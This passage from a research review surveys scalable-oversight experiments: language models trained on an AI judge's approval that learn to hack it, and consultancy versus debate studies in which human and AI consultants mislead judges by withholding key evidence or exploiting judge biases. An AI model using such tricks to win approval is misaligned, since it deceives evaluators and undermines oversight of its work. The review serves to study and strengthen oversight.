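| Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family | 57% → 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B, from Google | 76% → 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 48% → 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all accepting | 44% → 55% |

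Every judge accepted more wrong answers than before, so the policy had learned something more general than one model's quirks. But how far the exploit carried over depended a good deal on the judge. The increase was 9 points for Llama, compared with 26 for the judge used in training.

The size of Zhou's effect also depends on keeping the policy weak, because acceptance can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the policy could reason before answering, it started out about 84% accurate, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers, so a small average gap doesn't mean the errors are easy to catch.

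Zhou largely fixed this on these problems by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. The judge then accepted only 1% of wrong answers, since a judge that accepts only matching answers will approve a wrong one only if it has reached the same wrong answer. Telling the judge to solve the problem again and compare answers didn't help much, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers.

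With this method, the judge will reject right answers to problems it can't solve, so h can't exceed the judge's own accuracy on those problems. Kenton and colleagues' judge failed on about a third of the problems, so the method could have rejected many right solutions. It helps least where developers most need help, when the judge is much weaker than the policy.

### The judge's ability or the gap

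Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, and the policy hacked it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic recovered most of the lost accuracy, although both players used rhetoric heavily. Weakening a judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap between it and the policy, so this experiment can't show which of the two matters.

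If the gap in ability between the policy and the judge matters, every stronger policy needs a stronger judge, but a good enough judge might remain useful for longer if the judge's own ability matters instead.

Wang tried to separate the two by training two small policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, against various judges on school mathematics. This gave 12 pairings. Before training, Wang measured how well each judge told right answers from wrong ones, using the AUC, and set a threshold at which it accepted 80% of right answers. The main outcome was how much of the remaining room for false positives the policy went on to use:

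F = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

Here f₀ is the false positive rate before training and f is the rate later on. F is 0 if the rate hasn't changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer.

In one pairing, the smaller policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge with an AUC of 0.84. The judge accepted 26.5% of wrong answers at the start of training and 86% in steps 101 to 150, so F was about 0.81. On held-out problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

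Wang had chosen in advance to compare this pairing with the larger policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter judge. The 3-billion judge was 6.3 times the size of its policy, and the 7-billion judge was 4.9 times the size of its policy. If this size ratio determined how quickly F reached 0.5, it should have taken at least as long with the 3-billion judge. Instead, it took about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion judge, which was the better judge at the start. A second planned comparison gave a result in the same direction.

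Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be due to chance. Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Judge size was also a poor predictor across model families. Against the smaller policy, judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with an F of 0.37, 0.67 or 0.85, depending on the family.

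In the control, training with true labels raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. No judge produced a clear gain, so the judge's reward was the reason this policy did not clearly improve. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from true labels, which could be chance. The training may have been too short for it to learn much from any reward.

Each pairing had only two to four runs, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and that judge could solve the problems about as well as the policy could, so the study provides little evidence about weaker judges. Wang is the sole author and discloses that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all the computation and drafted the paper.

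The results still favour the judge's ability as an explanation, at least when the judge is as strong as the policy or stronger. The judge's ability also seems to matter when no model is trained on the verdicts. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

### Small verifiers and hurried people

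These experiments had no human evaluators. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an older OpenAI study, did have them, and it gives the most direct link between AI judges and people. It tested whether solutions that a small model could check would also be easier for people to check. The study used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old.

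Researchers trained a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions with true labels, including the latest ones, so it learned to catch the newest errors. This is an important difference from the 2026 studies, which used fixed judges.

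In the main human study, 75 people gave nearly 16,000 verdicts on solutions, with up to 45 seconds for each solution. Their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions improved over the rounds of training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and the prover was considerably better at solving the problems.

The researchers also trained a prover on correctness alone, with no verifier to convince. It became the best solver, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them. Training can therefore lead people to make more mistakes even when it never rewards approval, which is why a control like Wen and colleagues' is necessary.

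The evidence on misleading solutions is much weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report in their abstract that people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. They warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. The sneaky prover also earned reward for being wrong, so it is closer to a consultant with a wrong answer to defend than to an ordinary model trained on approval.

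The same pilot included a prover trained only to convince the verifier, a setup much closer to RLHF. People's accuracy on its solutions didn't differ significantly between rounds. This is very weak evidence that such training is harmless, because the study was flawed and compared only rounds that came after some training.

### What an AI judge's errors say about people

The reweighting that raises an AI judge's false positive rate would also raise a human evaluator's. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Their experiments support this for AI judges, since every policy they trained only on a judge's verdicts learned to hack that judge.

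A fixed AI judge is a good stand-in for the reward model in RLHF, which is also usually fixed while the policy trains against it, but a worse one for a human reviewer. The judge has no memory of earlier solutions, so a trick that works once can work thousands of times. A person who catches a trick can look out for it afterwards and warn colleagues, although people, unlike models, get tired.

The particular errors may not carry over to human evaluators either. A mathematician would probably not accept a solution because it contained a comment written to look like their own verdict. Other errors look more likely to fool people. In an example from Wang's study, a policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted it. A hurried person could easily miss that too, but anyone who redid the sum would catch it.

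An AI judge's error rates can't substitute for human ones. In Zhou's experiment, the rise in accepted errors ranged from 9 to 26 points depending on the AI judge, and people differ from the policy far more than another language model does. Kenton and colleagues warn that human oversight of much stronger systems may fail in different ways, because the judge and policy in their experiment had similar designs and training data. A direct test would be to give mathematicians enough time to check solutions from before and after judge-only training, without telling them which were which.

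## Human consultants and debaters arguing over a hidden text

Researchers don't need to train a model to measure how far a determined adviser can mislead a judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) at New York University (NYU) had people argue for right and wrong answers in front of judges who couldn't read the source. Later studies built on their comparison of consultancy with debate.

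The researchers did not train any adviser on the judges' approval, so the study can't show that RLHF produces misleading advisers.

### Who argued and what the judge could see

Nineteen people took part, serving as both advisers and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The judges were therefore about as skilled as the advisers and differed mainly in what they could read.

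The questions came from QuALITY and were about science-fiction stories averaging about 6,300 tokens. The researchers chose questions that most readers had got wrong in 45 seconds but every reader had got right with unlimited time. For each question, they kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge because the stories were fictional.

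Advisers could read the whole story, but the judge saw only what they wrote. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. A consultant had twice that allowance, which kept the total per round the same in both formats. The software highlighted verified quotations in yellow, so judges knew they appeared in the story.

In a debate, both advisers wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns with the judge. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer at every turn, and decided when to stop. Consultancy worked the same way but with one adviser, who had an even chance of defending the wrong answer. The judge knew which answer the consultant defended but not whether it was right, so a consultant who refused to answer questions would have looked suspicious.

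Sessions averaged about 1,000 words. The researchers paid judges by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard by their average score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1. A judge who continued twice and ended up 90% sure of an answer scored −0.25 if it was right and −3.42 if it was wrong. This rule rewards judges for reporting their true confidence and for stopping when they would learn little from another round. Advisers earned log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length.

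### How accurate the judges were

The researchers ran the same set-ups with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time, as the adviser. People judged every session. The margins of error below follow from the sample sizes, assuming that sessions are independent.

| Set-up | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Margin of error (95%) | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | ±6 points | −0.89 |
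| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | ±9 points | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | ±9 points | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | ±9 points | −1.16 |

The highest achievable accuracy was probably below 100%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty official answer. Michael and colleagues put the limit at about 92.5%.

Judges did ten points better in human debates than in human consultancies, but the evidence for this gap is weak. The p-value was 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges, and adjusting for the number of possible comparisons among four set-ups would push it above the usual threshold of 0.05. The debates also started earlier, in February 2023, while the consultancies started in June, when participants had plenty of practice at debating but were still learning consultancy. That inexperience could have hurt both judges and consultants, so it's hard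 to say which way it biased the result.

Judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time, yet their average score was worse than if they had answered 50% at the start and stopped there. Most of that shortfall comes from the penalty for length, which lowered their scores by about 0.2 points on average. But even without the penalty, they would have done no better than someone who always answered 50%, because they were overconfident. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always stated 74% would have scored −0.83. Debate reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

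### How often a wrong answer won

Human consultants deceived the judge in 40% of the consultancies where they defended a wrong answer. About half of the 96 consultancies were of this kind, so this is roughly 19 out of 48, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The false positive rate, f in the approval identity, was 0.40. If exactly half the consultants had the wrong answer, an overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of right answers (h ≈ 0.88). The judges could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they leaned towards believing the consultant.

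Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. Julian Michael, the paper's lead author, calls it "the stand in for RLHF" in a talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The comparison makes sense because both involve a single adviser that may be wrong and an evaluator who knows less. But a consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, while a model trained with RLHF chooses its own answer and may usually be right.

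The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends heavily on how often the adviser is right. With h at 0.88 and f at 0.40, about 31% of the answers that judges accept from consultants are wrong. If the adviser were right 90% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about 5% would be wrong. For a trained model, f might also be quite different, because the human consultants knew they had to mislead the judge, earned a score for doing it, and discussed tactics in feedback sessions.

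### What the judges missed

The researchers read every human session in which the judge was wrong and tagged the causes, often more than one per session. Each set-up had about 25 such sessions, so a few cases could change the percentages considerably.

In 52% of the consultancies where the judge reached the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style in only 8%. Wen and colleagues instead found invented evidence in their trained model's arguments. A consultant whose quotations are verified can't pass off invented text as part of the story, but can still leave out the passage that matters.

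In one example, from the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to some Cubans. The question was why he sold them. The correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The consultant defended the wrong answer with a real line in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

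The judge was suspicious and asked what someone defending the other answer would say. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans were later arrested with weapons, but called this a hard case to make. The consultant quoted a passage in which Pashkov pockets an invoice in the Cubans' room, but over eleven turns never revealed that Pashkov later left it in a stolen car to incriminate them. In the end, the judge gave the wrong answer a probability of 60%, while noting that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

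In a debate on the same question, the judge at first assigned a 70% probability to the wrong answer. The opposing debater then quoted the lines about the invoice in the stolen car, and the judge ended at 99% for the correct answer. Michael and colleagues picked this pair of sessions as an illustration, so it shows how an opponent can make such a difference but not how often one does.

Judges of consultancies did worse than judges of debates, even though they saw more of the story (5.8%, compared with 3.5%). They saw more because consultants quoted more per round than debaters and consultancies lasted longer, averaging 4.0 rounds compared with 2.7 for debates.

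Judges could sometimes overcome a consultant's selective quotation by choosing what the consultant had to quote. In another session, a judge kept asking for the text immediately before and after each quotation, and then for the gaps between them. This revealed evidence against the consultant's answer, and the judge chose the right one. The researchers say such successes were unusual.

Mistakes in debates had other causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument. In a third of the mistakes, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's reasoning. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters and more patient judges to prevent many of these mistakes. They expect consultancy to get worse as consultants become more skilled, because they would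 hide evidence better. Both predictions are plausible, but a more skilled dishonest debater might also find tricks that these students didn't.

### Differences between judges

The two best judges, both co-authors of the study, made no errors on the 36 human debates they judged between them. Every judge in the top half was right on at least 90% of their human debates, so the rest must have done considerably worse than the 84% average.

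Some of this spread is luck. If the two best judges had been 84% accurate, they would have had about a 0.2% chance of a perfect record across their 36 debates, but picking out the best performers afterwards makes such a record less surprising. The researchers also fitted a statistical model of how much judges differ in underlying skill. It estimates that in human debates, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 90% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below average about 80%.

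The differences can't come from knowledge of the subject, since none of the judges had read the stories. More likely, some judges asked better questions, waited longer before deciding, or understood the advisers' tactics. The perfect records also came from debates, in which an opponent was looking for the other side's lies, so they don't show that the same two people would have caught every dishonest consultant.

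### Earlier debates with the text in view

Two earlier experiments, also led by researchers at NYU, found no benefit from short debates. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a QuALITY passage. Some workers also saw quotations supporting each answer, and others saw the quotations and a written argument for each answer. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments didn't improve it further. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgment. Under the study's original scoring, judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Michael and colleagues point out that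 these judges needed the debate less because they could search the passage themselves, that they couldn't question the debaters, and that the debates ended after one rebuttal at most. Debate may therefore help mainly when the judge can't consult the source, though none of these experiments varied that condition alone.

### Why the AI consultants looked safer

Judges were right in 80% of AI consultancies and 74% of human ones. Splitting the sessions by whether the consultant had the right answer gives an explanation for this gap other than AI consultants being less dangerous.

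| Consultant | Right answers accepted (h) | Wrong answers accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | About 88% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% |

GPT-4 was less convincing than human consultants when it was right and far less convincing when it was wrong. It used only about a third of its quotation allowance, while the humans used about four-fifths. About a quarter of what it quoted was repeated, versus 2% for the humans. Judges also learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story or for the case for the other answer, and its replies often revealed when it was wrong. Michael and colleagues suggest that its training to be helpful and honest may have contributed to this weakness.

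The judges' accuracy therefore depended heavily on GPT-4 being bad at defending wrong answers. If a better arguer won with wrong answers as often as the human consultants did, and judges still accepted 74% of its right answers, judge accuracy would fall from 80% to 67%. The AI consultancy result describes one prompted model from 2023, so it would be a mistake to generalize its 13% to all AI advice.

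The same research group ran into this problem again with two models from 2024. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots in which five people who couldn't program had to work out what a piece of code would output. In the pilot with GPT-4 Turbo, they were right in all ten consultancies and eight out of ten debates. In the pilot with Claude 3 Opus, which used harder problems, they were right in nine out of ten consultancies and eight out of ten debates.

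In one consultancy, the code counted the sentences in "Hello world" that began with the word "I". The consultant had to defend the answer 1 instead of the correct answer, 0, and claimed that the input met the condition through an "abstract logic" in the code. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when its instructions suggested misleading the judge, and on easy problems it sometimes switched to arguing for the right answer.

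If an adviser can't mislead people who know nothing about the subject, the experiment can't test whether debate protects them from an adviser who can. The project's leader therefore didn't conclude that consultancy was safe or that debate had failed. The group dropped the project in that form, and the write-up recommends building models that argue persuasively for wrong answers. Other researchers have since selected and trained models to persuade judges, which is a harder test.

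## Language models selected or trained to persuade a judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made models more persuasive in steps and measured the judge's accuracy at each step. AI judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

The set-up resembled that of Michael and colleagues. The QuALITY questions had two possible answers, only the advisers could read the story, quotations were verified, and consultants had a doubled writing limit. Each session had three rounds.

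### How the models became more persuasive

Khan and colleagues relied mainly on selection instead of training. In best-of-N sampling, the adviser writes N versions of its argument and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. Like the judge, the second model, usually GPT-4-Turbo, had no access to the story, so it had to choose based on how convincing each version would sound to someone in the judge's position.

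In the other method, critique and refinement, a model writes several criticisms of a draft, the selecting model picks the most helpful one, and the adviser rewrites the draft. Both methods helped, but selection worked better for the same number of model calls. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains levelled off at about 16 versions.

Selecting the arguments a judge approves of is an easy substitute for training a model on that approval, since both favour whatever the judge tends to like. Unlike selection, though, training can teach the model arguments it doesn't already write.

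### How Khan and colleagues scored persuasiveness

The basic measure is the win rate, which is how often the judge picks a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice and swapped sides. The researchers ran a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

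P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Here E₁ and E₂ are the two ratings. Across the AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 had a rating of −60. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of debates between them. A developer can calculate these ratings without knowing the right answers.

The researchers also gave each debater separate ratings for defending right answers (E_right) and wrong answers (E_wrong). When a model debates a copy of itself, the formula turns into a prediction of the judge's accuracy:

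Accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_right − E_wrong)/400))

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings. If both rise by 100 points, the model is more persuasive but the judge's accuracy stays the same.

In the tournament, the gap grew as debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues then had copies of each model debate each other on a separate set of questions, and the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive models. This held for three AI judges. The relationship was weaker when a model other than the judge selected the arguments, and Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the trend is ambiguous among the strongest debaters.

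The table gives the results for GPT-4-Turbo advisers with best-of-16. The AI judge was also GPT-4-Turbo.

| What the judge had | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and both answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

Consultancy barely helped the AI judge because the judge accepted almost every answer the consultants defended. Let h and f be the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. When consultants defend right and wrong answers equally often, their win rate is (h + f)/2 and the judge's accuracy is (1 + h − f)/2. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Khan's judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Since its accuracy was 54%, it must have accepted over 86% of wrong answers.

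If a consultant always won, the judge's accuracy would be exactly 50%, so accuracy must eventually fall if the win rate keeps rising. It fell early here because selection helped consultants more when they argued for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already defend right answers well and wrong ones badly, so they have more room to improve on the wrong ones.

### Why an opponent changes the effect

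Suppose each argument has some strength. A consultancy judge accepts an answer if the argument for it is strong enough, while a debate judge compares two arguments and picks the answer with the stronger one. Anything that equally strengthens the arguments for right and wrong answers will lead the consultancy judge to accept more wrong answers, but won't change which answer the debate judge picks.

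The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The argument for the right answer starts with a strength of 1, and the argument for the wrong answer starts with 0. The consultancy judge accepts an argument of strength s with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 0.5)). The debate judge picks the right answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the strength of the argument for the right answer minus the strength of the argument for the wrong one.

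| Effect of more persuasive advisers | Consultancy accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 62% | 73% |
| Both arguments gain 2 | 55% | 73% |
| Right argument gains 2, wrong one gains 1.5 | 60% | 82% |
| Right argument gains 1, wrong one gains 2 | 50% | 50% |

In the third row, the same advisers help the debate judge and harm the consultancy judge, even though persuasion favours the truth. The last row shows that the argument for debate fails if better technique helps the wrong side more, because an opponent then doesn't protect the judge.

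How persuasion affects the judge's accuracy depends on what the judge can check. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and let the advisers only argue, the AI judge became less accurate in both formats, because an adviser defending a wrong answer could invent a story. When they removed the arguments and left only the quotations, the judge did better than with both. The verified quotations therefore helped the judge, while the arguments helped advisers who were defending wrong answers. More persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations, which probably explains much of why these debaters helped the judge.

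Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to debates in which advisers can present verified evidence. They also had to set strict word limits on the arguments, because the AI judge favoured longer ones even when they were worse.

### Human judges and hidden evidence

Khan and colleagues also tested human judges. They recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. In some sessions they read a finished transcript, and in others they could question the advisers.

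Judges reached the wrong verdict in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Debate's advantage was clear when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) but only just significant when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). Letting judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates.

The researchers read all 161 sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled each with one or more causes. These are the main causes.

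| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| Judge trusted a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Adviser with the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Judge misread something or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Quotations could not easily establish the right answer | 5% | 26% |
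| Right answer required large inferences beyond the text | 4% | 14% |
| Debater with the right answer did not respond adequately to the other side | – | 26% |

Michael and colleagues had found the same leading cause with human consultants, where it accounted for 52% of wrong verdicts. Judges often suspected that a consultant was leaving something out and asked about it, but they usually couldn't get the missing information. An honest consultant with no contrary evidence and a dishonest one hiding some will both offer none, so the judge learns little from asking.

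The table also gives a rough idea of the false positive rate. If 74% of the errors involved evidence hidden by a dishonest consultant, then judges wrongly accepted an answer for this reason in about 16% of all consultancies. Consultants were dishonest about half the time, so judges must have accepted at least about a third of wrong answers. The rate would be at most about 44%, if every error were a wrong acceptance. The student debaters who served as consultants in the earlier study deceived their judges 40% of the time, so these models probably deceived judges about as often.

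Most errors in debates occurred because the debater defending the right answer argued poorly. Often, the story contained a quotation that would have settled the question, but the debater didn't use it. Better debaters could fix this, but they can't do much when no quotation establishes the answer.

The evidence that persuasiveness improves debates is weaker for human judges than for AI judges. The researchers collected 519 more human verdicts on sessions with two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Both models fooled people less as consultants, but their debates led to less accurate verdicts. They are also weaker models overall, so they may have been worse at finding evidence. Across the experiments with GPT-4 models, accuracy in finished debates ranged only from 86% to 92%, and one of those experiments used no selection or revision. The questions differed between experiments,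 but the results don't clearly show that selecting for persuasion helped human judges beyond the benefit of using a better model.

The two weaker models were about equally persuasive to people, although their Elo ratings with AI judges were 139 points apart.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

In Khan's set-up, debaters helped partly by showing the judge a text it couldn't otherwise see. Most reviewers can see the work they are reviewing but may struggle to understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested what happens without hidden information in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. The advisers were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were all AI models, most of them weaker.

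Comparing debate with consultancy shows the effect of hearing an opponent. Comparing it with a judge that answers alone shows whether the debate is worth having at all. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but the second comparison gave mixed results:

- **Hidden article:** Judges did better with a debate than alone, except for the weakest judge. All of them did better still when they could read the article themselves.
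- **Nothing hidden, text only:** GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.
- **Questions with images:** There was no significant difference.

Much of debate's benefit in the reading experiments therefore seems to come from giving the judge text it lacks. When the judge already has the full text, debate can outperform consultancy without helping the judge, because a consultant who is wrong half the time can make the judge less accurate than it would be alone.

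Persuasiveness also had less effect on the judge's accuracy. Choosing the best of four arguments raised the debaters' Elo ratings but didn't significantly change accuracy. Stronger models led to more accurate verdicts on the tasks with a hidden article, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found, and debaters differed little on the other text tasks. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports similarly small effects in a protocol designed to resolve disagreements. With GPT-4o, the judge was right on 85 of 126 questions without selection and 89 with best-of-four; with Claude, it was right on 85 and 84.

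Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants that choose their own answer, which is closer to how people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. Kenton's consultants chose the right answer for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

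The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. A judge like this can still be accurate, since one that always accepted the consultant's answer would be right 88% of the time on the first group of questions. But training on its verdicts would give the consultant no incentive to be right, because a wrong answer would be as likely to convince the judge as a right one.

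When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught far more of the model's wrong choices, but also rejected more of its right ones. Kenton and colleagues got this result by reusing sessions in which the assigned answer happened to match the one the model would have chosen.

### Training models to win

Arnesen and colleagues trained models to persuade a judge, rather than relying on selection. They started with a version of Llama-3-8B that could process a whole QuALITY story, and used transcripts of earlier debates to teach it to argue. They then trained one copy to win debates and another to win consultancies. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts from the two earlier QuALITY studies, partly because GPT-4-Turbo without this fine-tuning had agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

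The training used a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers played out the debate after each one. A speech's reward, r, was the judge's average final confidence in that side. Ordinary DPO records only which speech did better. The modified version also uses the size of the difference, by training the model to prefer the first speech with probability

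1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₀ − r₁)))

where r₀ and r₁ are the two rewards and γ was 7 for debate. If one speech left the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target would be 80%.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy in debates rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although training never used the correct answers to set the reward. The consultant's win rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy when it heard the consultant showed no clear trend.

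The judge's flat accuracy hides a rise in how often it accepted wrong answers. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, h − f stayed at 0.36. A win rate of 36% then implies that the judge accepted 54% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, and a win rate of 50% implies 68% and 32%. Training would have nearly doubled the false positive rate, but accuracy would not have changed because acceptance of right answers also rose by 14 percentage points. This resembles Wen and colleagues' finding that approval rose without better answers, except that this consultant had to defend whatever answer it was assigned.

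### What debate adds to consultancy

A debate differs from an ordinary consultancy in several ways. To separate them, Arnesen and colleagues tested two intermediate versions, both using the trained consultant.

| Set-up | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled (paired) consultancy | A separate case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
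| Double consultancy | Both cases together | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Ensembling corrects for a judge that is generally too trusting or too sceptical. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in the right answer after reading the case for it, and 70% confident in the wrong answer after reading the case for that one. In single consultancy, it would accept whichever answer the consultant argued for and be right half the time. Averaging gives the right answer (80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%, so the judge chooses correctly. Ensembling accounted for 4 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate.

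Double consultancy also lets the judge compare the cases directly, which raised accuracy by another 3 points. The last 2 points could come from the debaters' replies to each other or from their training against an opponent. The replies probably contributed little, because judges were just as accurate when debates had only an opening speech.

Training against an opponent did produce different behavior. The debater almost doubled the number of words it quoted from the story. The consultant seems to have quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. An opponent makes it easier for the judge to notice unsupported claims, so training rewards the debater more for providing evidence.

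The debater's skills also carried over better to a new judge. Arnesen and colleagues compared the win rates of successive versions of each model under the trained judge with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultant had partly learned what worked on one judge. This is mildly reassuring because the consultant's tricks may work less well on people, but the study had no human judges to test that.

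### Arguing against a model's own beliefs

The case for debate assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Assigning a model a wrong answer to defend tests this only if the model believes the answer is wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured models' beliefs before having them argue.

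One study used 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. Four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each question five times, and the study kept only questions on which the models' answers stayed consistent when the wording changed. The models then argued both for and against their usual answers, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

All four models were more persuasive when defending the answer they usually gave, in both debate and consultancy. But in blind comparisons of individual arguments, GPT-5 rated those against the model's usual answer as clearer and more relevant.

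Carro and colleagues take the first result as evidence that lying is harder. However, the judge chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of trials on average, whoever was arguing. If the judge and the debaters tended to hold the same opinions, the debaters would win more often when arguing for their own, even if they argued no better. Questions of opinion also have no gold labels, so the study can't show whether the judge became more accurate.

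If the advantage is real, it goes to the side that matches the model's belief, so it could work against the truth when the model is mistaken. The same four models also often abandoned their usual answer when they could choose which side to defend and knew that the judge was likely to disagree with them. They did this much less when they were given no description of the judge.

### When a critic helps

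The results so far suggest that an opponent helps most when it gives the judge something to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with newer models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. One model proposed and defended an answer, and a critic then chose whether to agree, so neither had to defend an assigned answer. All the judges were AI models.

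Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of advisers and judges. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the share of right answers it rejected barely changed. On the programming problems, a second consultant wasn't an adequate substitute for the critic, because two consultants defending their own solutions provide no independent check.

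Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings in which the critic helped the judge and those in which it didn't. The first is that, in the successful pairings, the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the judge was alone. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better, so the judge had nothing to gain from listening to it.

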